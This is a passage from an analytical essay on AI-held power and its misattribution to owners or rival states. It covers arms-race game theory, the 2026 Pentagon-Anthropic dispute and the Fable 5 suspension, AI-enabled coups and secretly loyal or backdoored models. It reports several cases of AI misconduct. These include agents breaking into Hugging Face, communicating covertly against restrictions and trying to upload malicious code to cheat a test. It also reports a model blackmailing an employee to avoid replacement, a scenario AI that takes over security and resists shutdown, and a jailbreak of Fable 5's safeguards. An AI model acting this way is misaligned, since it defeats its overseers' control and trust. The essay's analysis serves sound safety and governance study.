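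This strategy clearly distinguishes a rival state from its AI when it explains why the AI is dangerous. A rival that controls a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, but if it loses control, the AI itself becomes the threat. The strategy recommends the same response in both cases. A government that wrongly thought the rival was in full control would therefore attack the same data centre as one that suspected the AI, so misattribution might do no harm.

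That reasoning works best for an AI that is still in training and depends on a few large buildings. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary services and to spare data centres that only run AI for consumers. This is sensible, since disabling them could shut down software that hospitals use. States following this advice would also spare the drug company's AI. But the paper warns that people could lose control through ordinary services too. In that account, companies start by letting AI write emails and eventually let it manage departments and supply chains, until shutting it down would threaten people's livelihoods.

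Threats could also change how much the principal trusts its AI. A government that expects hackers to attack its data centre needs defenders who work all night and react in seconds, and its own AI may be the best candidate. In AI 2027, this is how Agent-4 comes to run OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Secret sabotage could also make misalignment harder to recognise, because developers might blame foreign interference when a misaligned AI behaved strangely. The tampering might even give the AI aims that nobody intended.

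Rendall and colleagues doubt that threats to stop a rival's AI project would be very credible. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could make them less likely to start a preventive war but also less likely to notice a misaligned AI. A government might risk war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, just as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to stop a shift in the balance of power.

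*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests less violent measures, including inspections and off-switches that several states would control jointly. A joint off-switch would reduce AI-held power more directly than most forms of sabotage, because people could use it to take power back without first damaging anything. It would have to work even if the AI objected, and the states would have to trust one another not to use it during an ordinary quarrel.

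### Why a race can look worthwhile

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the main assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence. These are that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well-informed and mostly concerned with survival. They conclude that on these assumptions a race would be self-defeating. It might provoke a war before anyone won, and the winner might lose control of the AI. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. They therefore distinguish the rival state from its AI and from the insiders who command the AI.

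This separation doesn't necessarily change what a state does. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds, and so a 10 percent chance of disaster. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one instead. It considers a superintelligence that China controls as bad as one that nobody controls, so it prefers the 10 percent risk of building one itself, even though it knows that the AI and the Chinese government are different things.

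Katzke and Futerman think the two countries can avoid this outcome, because each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table shows their illustrative payoffs for each country, with higher numbers being better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
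| A holds back | 10 for each | 0 for A, 2 for B |
| A races | 2 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 10p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should hold back if p is more than one in nine, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that two countries could keep such an agreement even if they couldn't check each other's compliance perfectly.

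Misattribution can undo this result by making victory look better than it is. Racing alone earns A only 2 because victory is dangerous. A government that assumed its AI would always obey might value victory at 12. Racing would then be worth 12p + (1 − p), or 1 + 11p, which is always more than 10p. The government would race even if it were certain that B would hold back, so it would see a prisoner's dilemma instead of a trust dilemma.

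Suppose the government accepts that it might lose control of the AI, which would make victory worthless. If it puts the chance of this at q, victory is worth 12(1 − q), which is less than 10 when q is above one in six. A government that put the risk that high and trusted its rival would again prefer to hold back. Its choice depends on whether it counts the AI's future power as its own, and it has to choose before the AI exists.

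Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes loss of control more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. A decisive lead would probably require AI to improve very fast, which would leave developers little time to find new ways of controlling it. Their proposed treaty would cover only frontier general-purpose AI projects, which they expect to be easy to recognise because they need enormous data centres. They consider a treaty on all AI infeasible. Their treaty might prevent a misaligned superintelligence, but it wouldn't reduce the power that a less capable AI had already gained by running companies and ministries.

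### Helping a rival control its AI

Rendall and colleagues separate a state from its AI most clearly. They warn that an American race against China could end in a Chinese victory, a war or the loss of human control, and they describe the last as a race that the AI itself wins. They also doubt that China has been racing to superintelligence, and quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that this claim has been promoted almost entirely by people connected with the United States. If this is right, Americans who race because they believe China is racing may help to push China into it.

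They recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control, even with China, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This recommendation follows from their distinction between the rival state and its AI, and would make little sense to someone who saw only the state. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

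In the two-rival model, suppose B shares safety research that lets A's leaders reduce their AI's part of A's capacity from 60 points to 20. AI-held power falls to 36 out of 180, or 20 percent, which is lower than B achieved by any build-up or attack. But A's capacity is still 100, and its leaders can now count on 80 points instead of 40, which puts them ahead of B's leaders, who have 64.

Whether B should share the research therefore depends on how much it fears A's leaders compared with A's AI. The Americans had an easier choice about sharing permissive action links, because firmer control of its missiles would not have let the Soviet government do more damage in a deliberate attack. A government with firmer control of its AI might be able to do much more.

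## Why a government may protect the AI as a national asset

Rivals tend to fear a company's growing power, but the company's own government may welcome it. In the drug company example, the government had begun to call the company a national champion. If the AI holds part of the company's power, a government that protects the company also protects the AI, whether or not it knows the two are different.

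### From useful tool to protected asset

A government could come to protect an AI in four steps:

1. It depends on the AI. A ministry uses a model for routine work, designs its procedures around it, and eventually can't do the work any other way.
2. It counts the AI as part of the country's strength, as it would count warships or oil reserves.
3. It shields the AI. It classifies what the model does, keeps foreign inspectors away, and supplies money, chips and contracts.
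4. It hears warnings about the AI as help to a rival, because anyone who wants the model switched off seems to want the country weaker.

An AI can first hold power of its own when the government comes to depend on it, since the government may then be unable to take back the AI's work in time. That power could most easily grow unnoticed once the government is shielding the AI, because independent researchers would have lost access and the officials who still had it would be running the programme and hoping for its success. If one of those officials did notice something odd, colleagues focused on a rival state might not want to hear it.

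All this also makes it harder to justify switching the AI off. Suppose a misaligned model would do 1,000 units of harm, and switching it off would do C units. A government that simply compares expected harms should switch it off if the probability of misalignment is greater than C/1,000. If C is 10, that threshold is 1 percent. If C rises to 400 because the ministry can no longer work without the model, the threshold rises to 40 percent. Rivalry raises C further, because a shutdown would also give the rival a lead. In AI 2027, for example, the race with China keeps the American government from stopping an AI that it has reason to distrust.

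The possible harm would probably grow too as the model gained access to more systems, which would lower the threshold again. But while officials can estimate fairly well what they would lose in a shutdown, secrecy may keep them from learning how likely the harm is or how bad it could be.

Kokotajlo's discussion of Hernán Cortés offers a partial parallel. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards when they arrived in 1519, then joined them against the Aztecs, their enemies for generations. The Tlaxcalans could judge the Spaniards by their usefulness in a war already under way. A government preoccupied with a familiar rival might judge its AI the same way.

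The parallel fails in several places. The Tlaxcalans knew that the Spaniards were armed strangers with their own aims, while an official sees an AI as a product that a domestic company built and trained. Cortés could get reinforcements from across the sea, and smallpox killed many of his opponents, whereas an AI that runs in its owner's data centres depends on that owner for electricity. Tlaxcala also kept privileges under Spanish rule that other peoples lost, so its leaders may have made a sensible choice among bad ones. The history illustrates how an old enemy can make a new ally look attractive, but we can't infer from it whether an AI would turn on the government that relied on it.

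### The Pentagon finds that it depends on Claude

The US military's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showed the government that it depended on the company. Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?* that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

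In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked the defence contractor Palantir whether the operation had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic has described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, saw it as a possible threat. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael imagined the software failing or refusing to work in the next fight, with American lives at risk. He raised this with the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, and called it "a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

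Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a later court opinion. Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on February 26. He formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Before the deadline, officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to get fuller use of Claude without the company's consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the threats contradictory because one implied that the company was a security risk and the other implied that Claude was essential to security (Fortune, 2026). But both can be true, because a department faces a security risk when it can't do without a system that somebody else controls.

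Michael had asked what would happen if Claude refused, a question close to the divergence test. He then attributed any refusal to the company. Fortune (2026) quotes posts in which he accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". He also described Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic trains into the model, as a corporate attempt to impose laws on Americans.

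Anthropic wrote both the contract terms and the constitution, so it was reasonable to hold the company responsible for the limits in them. But a model can also refuse for reasons its developer never intended, and a department that assumes every refusal is company policy would probably be slow to consider that possibility.

Both sides had serious arguments about which people should be in charge. According to Fried, the Pentagon argues that interpreting words such as "weapon" takes legal and political judgement, which democracies leave to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If every supplier had its own rules, an operation might satisfy one company's policy and break another's during a crisis. In Fried's summary, Anthropic argues that developers can't disclaim responsibility for what customers do with their systems.

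The courts also divided. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for its refusal, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington, considering a different legal rule, upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

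The Pentagon's remedy may still have reduced any power an AI could have held there. Defense One (2026) describes Michael's drive to use more suppliers, and an Oracle executive said officials wanted cloud companies to make their systems work together so the military would not be tied to one model. A department that can change models easily has less to fear from any of them. But if the department also stopped suppliers from suspending their service, one fewer party could turn off a model that had begun to misbehave.

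Other countries may also want an AI company that its own government has rejected. After Washington broke with Anthropic, a German Social Democrat called this a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" for Germany and Europe and proposed offering the company a home there, according to DW's *AI* (2026). A government that knows a rival would welcome the company has another reason to keep it.

### Eighteen days in June

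The dispute was still in court when the government acted against two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

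According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter on June 12 ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it took both models offline for everyone and kept its other models available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

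The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in showing that the problem was minor, but it named the models, so others could check the results.

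On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models and more help testing them.

The government may have had reasons beyond the stated one. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) writes that the government may have wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too, and used export controls because they were the tool available. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. But even as the government restricted the model, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the administration wanted the problem fixed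 and Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026).

All the public explanations concerned people who might misuse the model. When access returned, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He may not have meant the word as AI researchers use it. A model could be hard for foreign hackers to exploit and still have goals of its own, so the order doesn't show that the government would have recognised power held by an AI.

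### Whom the allies blamed

Most allied politicians blamed Washington, or their own countries' dependence on it. In *'Wake-up call': Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access*, Rennolds (2026) collected statements from seven French, British and Dutch politicians, none of whom blamed Anthropic or called the models dangerous. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The former British armed forces minister Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

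Sitting governments made similar complaints. President Emmanuel Macron warned that "we won't buy any models" from these companies if someone could "just flip the switch" overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union negotiated with the White House over access because Anthropic could not restore it alone. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* (2026).

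Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong and that the problem was overreliance on certain models (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Carney, who led Canada's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, compared this overreliance to the links between banks that had spread the crisis. He also accepted that Washington had identified "some risks" in the models, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

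A few Europeans did name the models as a problem. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that such systems raised serious cybersecurity concerns, and added that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes both remarks. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, went further, arguing that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were insufficient. Shamir, who quotes her, disagrees because European defenders need such models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Regnier and Salla were both talking about cybersecurity, not about a model gaining power for itself.

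The episode also shows how quickly people can treat caution about AI as a tactic serving somebody else's interests. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, says that renewed talk of "existential risk" serves to justify locking down the most advanced models, and so limits competition. In America, more than 170 technology executives signed a letter saying that the restrictions endangered the country's lead in AI while China advanced. They may well have been right, given what Anthropic found about weaker models. But someone could make the same argument against restricting a model that really was dangerous, so officials would need separate evidence to tell the two cases apart.

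The most popular remedy was for countries to build their own AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts about 46 countries that have put public money into some 135 such projects, many of which began before June. If France ran its ministries on a French model, Washington couldn't cut off their access to it. But the French government might understand no better what the model could do against its wishes, and would have one more reason to defend the model.

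Carney's advice to have more than one option would do more to limit AI-held power, because a government with several interchangeable models can drop one. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested that Europe could concentrate on smaller, more efficient models. She says in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) that talk of being left behind in a race helps the companies that develop the technology.

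### If the government owned the company

Some politicians want the government to own part of AI companies as well as protect them. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for the government to hold half of each large AI company. It also mentions reports that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. The paper calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation, and shareholdings or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation.

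A government can also take control without buying anything. In the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship*, legal scholars Michael Endrias and Alan Rozenshtein say Hegseth's approach to Anthropic looked more like the start of a partial nationalisation than a judgement about supply-chain risk.

Ownership would give the government a financial reason to ignore warnings. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If the government had owned half of the company, a safety scandal that cut its value by a tenth would have cost the public about $48 billion. The officials deciding whether to investigate would work for the same government that stood to lose the money. Governments already have a weaker form of this interest in any large company because they tax it.

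The R Street Institute objects mainly on other grounds. It argues that officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and that markets find good answers better by letting many firms try. It also sees dangers to free speech, and prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules. Its argument about competition is also relevant to AI-held power, because a government that had backed one national champion would have fewer models to turn to if that company's AI went wrong.

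The best argument for public ownership, as far as AI-held power is concerned, is that it might let the government inspect the company. An owner can demand records and put its own people inside the company, and a government doesn't have to maximise profit. But a shareholding gives only formal authority. A government that bought half of a company and then approved whatever management proposed would learn very little. Governments can also inspect companies they don't own. Anthropic promised the US government early access to its models, although the government owned no shares in the company.

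Even when the home government can inspect a model, outsiders may not be able to. In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was left out of pre-release tests of a newer model, Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency had only just begun testing Mythos 5, after months of talks. It is unclear why Anthropic left out the British institute, and the decision may have had nothing to do with the US government. But if outside testers no longer take part, the only remaining inspectors will work for a government that wants the model to succeed.

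### How long the off switch keeps working

The June order is good evidence that a state won't always protect a model it considers strategic. The US government sent a letter on a Friday afternoon, and by the next morning two of the world's most capable models were unavailable everywhere. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. People could take back whatever power those models had in a matter of hours, so very little of it was AI-held by the definition used here.

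The models were also three days old, and few people had come to rely on them. Shamir pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and remained available, and that Europe had not yet built leading American models deeply into its public administration or critical infrastructure. Another researcher, Jonas Geiping, warned in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that a cutoff could seriously damage an economy once its processes can't function without strong AI.

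The older Claude models at the Pentagon are a better guide to what happens after people come to depend on an AI. The department's 180-day deadline for removing them passed on September 2. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was still moving classified work to other systems.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
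|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | 3 days | About 8 months on classified networks |
| Time to stop using it | Hours | More than 6 months |
| Replacement | Other models already available | New systems and new working habits |

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Pentagon chose an orderly replacement while its lawyers were still in court. In an emergency it could presumably have cut Claude off much sooner, but the prospect of disruption would make officials hesitate. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that the change would be hardest for the people who had most customised the way they worked with Claude. Staff might also keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones.

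Governments may also find it easier to cut off other people's access to an AI than their own. The June order targeted foreigners, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. A government that had to stop its own tax collection or air defence would do itself much more harm, and some of its own officials would ask it to wait.

Neither case involved an AI that resisted. In June the order went to a company whose staff could still turn the models off. If a misaligned AI ran the company's security, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, the same order might reach staff who could no longer carry it out. If someone had already stolen the model, the order would not affect copies on other people's computers.

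## When blaming the human owner is right, or does no harm

In June 2026, Anthropic's staff could switch off Fable 5 within hours, so humans held the power that came with the model. Wherever that is true, rivals and regulators are right to focus on the company. They may also have good reasons to focus on it when its AI has goals of its own, because an attack on the owner can weaken the AI too, and because an owner that can blame its AI has an easy excuse.

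### A person with an obedient AI

In an AI-enabled coup, the power belongs to a person even though AI systems do almost all the work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought note that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out decisions, and any of them might refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt one, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials, those people can no longer stop a coup by refusing to cooperate.

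A leader might seize power by openly insisting that AI systems obey them. In one of Forethought's examples, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if they conflict. Someone might also build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person, or a few people might keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons or hacking. People seizing power wouldn't need to control a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the others from intervening.

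Outsiders can blame the right person and still be too late. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a company that automates its own AI research, then whole industries, and builds a huge stock of factories and robots. The government correctly sees whose power is growing and tries to break the company up as a monopoly. The chief executive then has the robots build tiny drones, which he uses against military and government leaders.

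The AI Futures Project's scenario of a chief executive taking over shows how this could happen less visibly. In July 2027, the head of OpenBrain expects the government to push him aside. He can use a version of the company's AI that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. Under cover of an investigation into spies, he gets a few submissive employees to give him the access he lacks, and copies of the AI then retrain the company's other systems to serve him. The government later takes away his special privileges and sets up an oversight committee with formal authority. By then he no longer needs the privileges, because each generation of AI passes its loyalty to him on to the next, so he keeps the real authority.

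A chief executive's rivals distrust him and demand to test his AI for hidden loyalties. The tests find nothing, because the AI can recognise and manipulate them, and officials attribute the rivals' remaining doubts to envy. The chief executive ends up holding the real power, while the president signs what the chief executive has already negotiated.

Members of the AI Futures Project guess that, if AI itself doesn't take over, there is a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator. Someone who gives AI takeover a 30 percent chance would multiply those figures by 0.7, for an overall chance of 1.4 to 14 percent. Including small groups as well as lone executives would raise the overall chance.

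The scenario conveniently assumes that one company is well ahead of its competitors and that its head is hungry for power. It also assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. The AI Futures Project admits that the last two assumptions are in tension, because an executive who can't inspect his AI's goals can't be sure that it is loyal to him either. From outside, his success would look almost the same as a plot in which the AI used him and later turned on him. Davidson and his co-authors also think that a coup relying on secretly misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI seized power from the plotters.

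It makes sense to stop an executive before he attempts a coup, whether or not an AI is using him. That question would matter more after a coup, because an executive whom the AI had been using might be the one person with both the motive and the access to help stop the AI.

### When a planted loyalty looks like the AI's own aim

Secret loyalties could also lead people to blame an AI for what a person has done. A model has a secret loyalty if it advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing (Kwon and colleagues, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*). Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that the loyalty might show only after a particular trigger or influence the model all the time. The model might take one action chosen in advance or use its own judgement about how to help. A model that relies more on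 its own judgement will look more like an AI with its own aims.

For attribution, it matters whether somebody planted an AI's hidden goal, though *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* anticipates that readers may see secret loyalties as merely the old worry about AIs with hidden goals. Suppose auditors discover that the drug company's AI has been steering contracts to an obscure supplier. If the AI picked up a strange goal during training, the directors should suspend it and have it retrained. If the finance director planted the goal and secretly owns the supplier, they need to investigate him. He would probably agree that the AI had malfunctioned, to avoid suspicion, and might offer to supervise the repairs.

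Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train simple secret loyalties into models whose weights are public. They also mention a leading commercial model that consistently consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though that doesn't prove anyone intended this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to a politician in small models. Auditors who could only question the models rarely found the loyalty, even when they knew whom it served.

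The hidden beneficiary could be a foreign state. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests that a state could gain considerable leverage by subverting a widely used American model, with the United States largely unaware. Other countries would then see an American company growing stronger and miss the state that benefited. An investigator who caught the model misbehaving might also miss it, by concluding that the AI was misaligned. The post adds that such a loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if several conditions held at once, including that the state could train the AI to be loyal.

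### Whether a human takeover would be worse

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson questions the common assumption that losing control to an AI would be worse than losing it to a person. Developers try to reward an AI only for appearing kind and helpful, whereas evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded people for being selfish. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

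Comparing AI takeover with human takeover means comparing an AI that seizes power with a person who does, since the average AI or person wouldn't. An AI takeover would show that attempts to make the AI accept human correction had failed, but its developers might still have given it some decent values. A person who took over would be more likely than most to be callous or self-obsessed, and could also be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson adds that a very capable AI might avoid some disastrous blunders that a human ruler would make.

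Davidson also gives reasons why a human takeover might be less bad than an AI takeover. We know roughly what people value, and much less about what a future AI would. Developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward results, with little attention to kindness. Such an AI might pursue a future with almost nothing in it that people care about. A human ruler might behave better once he had everything than he did while gaining power. On balance, Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

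The weakest part of this argument is the evidence from today's models. A misaligned AI waiting for its chance would also be kind and patient in the meantime, so their good behavior is little evidence about the AIs that would take over. But the argument matters here even if it only partly succeeds. Forethought also warns that coup leaders could use AI to hold on to power indefinitely, so people couldn't count on outliving a dictator. Someone deciding whether to watch the owner or the AI shouldn't assume that the owner is the lesser danger.

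### When the AI falls with its owner

An AI that runs in its owner's data centre needs the owner's chips, electricity, money and legal standing. Mistakenly blaming the owner may therefore do no harm, because a government that cuts off the owner's power supply will stop the AI even if nobody knows that its plans differed from the owner's. The same may be true of the attacks on data centres discussed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Blaming the owner might even help, since governments have long experience of acting against companies and hostile states.

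This is a good objection when the AI runs only on machines that the owner controls, works for nobody else, and depends on what the attack takes away. These conditions held well enough for the June order.

Copies elsewhere are the most obvious exception, since bankrupting the original owner does not stop a stolen copy. An ordinary bankruptcy might not stop the original either. Liquidators try to get a good price for a failed company's assets, and a working AI with its contracts in place would sell for more than used servers. The AI could survive the sale and end up with a new owner who understood it less well.

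An AI that serves several owners can also survive the loss of one. Suppose the drug company rents its model and accounts for 40 percent of the computing power used by all the model's copies. Sanctions then close the company. If its business disappears, the model loses that 40 percent. But if three-quarters of the business goes to competitors that use the same model, the loss is 10 percent, and if all of it does, the model loses nothing. This matters most if the copies would act together, since otherwise no single AI has kept the power.

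A rival may also respond to the owner's strength by building more AI, which in the two-rival model could raise the total power held by AI.

A sudden and complete cutoff can work even if the people who order it misunderstand whom they are fighting. But most sanctions take months and are incomplete. In the meantime the company would look for new suppliers and sources of money, and it would probably ask its AI to find them.

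### A convenient excuse

People who worry about misattribution could make it easier to blame an AI for what its owner did. If people accept that an AI can hold power its owner can't take back, a company can blame the AI whenever something goes wrong.

A Canadian tribunal has already heard a simple case of this kind. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and then couldn't get the refund.

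In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (his wording, not the airline's), and called the submission "remarkable". He ruled that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

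A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but American law has moved in a similar direction. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software employers use to screen candidates. She saw no good reason to distinguish between decisions by software and decisions by people. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop or use an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

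The 2022 experiment on delegating to machines suggests that the excuse may still work outside court. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's scenario goes ahead partly because he expects plausible deniability if the plan fails.

Holding a company liable for what its AI did doesn't show that the company could have stopped it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, but also say that nobody has fully solved the problem of preventing future incidents.

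A company that says it lost control of its AI should therefore end up worse off for saying so. It would still owe the damages, and it would have told its regulator that it was running something it couldn't stop. The regulator would have good grounds to suspend the AI until the company could show that it was able to stop it.

Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, because a company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of harm. It also can't lead directors to take precautions against dangers they don't know about.

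### Whether there is a separate actor at all

Today's AI systems may have no lasting aims, in which case their owners are the only party that could be gaining power. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades while control stays mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing part of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI. They consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. If they are right, the power AI produces belongs to those who control it, and attributing it to them is accurate.

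Several incidents in 2026 tested this view. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, used an old wiki website to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. In a September essay responding to the incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity.

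They still think the incidents are mainly about security. Known methods of *control*, meaning limits on what an agent can do whatever its aims, would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. They expect extra money to do more good in control than in *alignment*, which means giving an AI the right aims. They also think the incidents support their belief that AI will develop without sudden jumps, because the agents' misconduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

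In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra make a more philosophical objection. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story that people have already set in motion. They argue that a person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it still makes sense, and so becomes responsible for it. A model, in their view, can't do this, even if it has a body or can learn from results. They therefore deny that the Hugging Face intrusion was a case of rogue AI, and say the same of an Anthropic model that, in a test, blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also objects to the word "rogue", calling it a misleading comparison with people that obscures more important issues.

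The Hugging Face agents' narrow aims are the strongest point in favour of this. They were trying to cheat on a test, and once it was over they had no evident use for what they had taken. An AI whose aims end with each task won't spend three years building a position inside a drug company.

But an AI doesn't need deep convictions to hold power. A plot extender could run a company's payments for years, and its notes and standing instructions could carry an aim from one day to the next. If it began to do harm and the directors couldn't take back control of the payments, it wouldn't help them that the model had never reflected on its plans. Archer and Suhendra may be right that a model can't be *responsible* for what it does, but whether its owner can stop it is a separate question.

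Kapoor and Narayanan's case depends more directly on whether control works. If it does, an owner can always take back what its AI has gained, so there is hardly any AI-held power to misattribute, whatever the AI's aims. They are cautiously optimistic that control will keep pace, but only if companies and governments invest enough in it. Their case therefore offers no reassurance about a company that skips the precautions.

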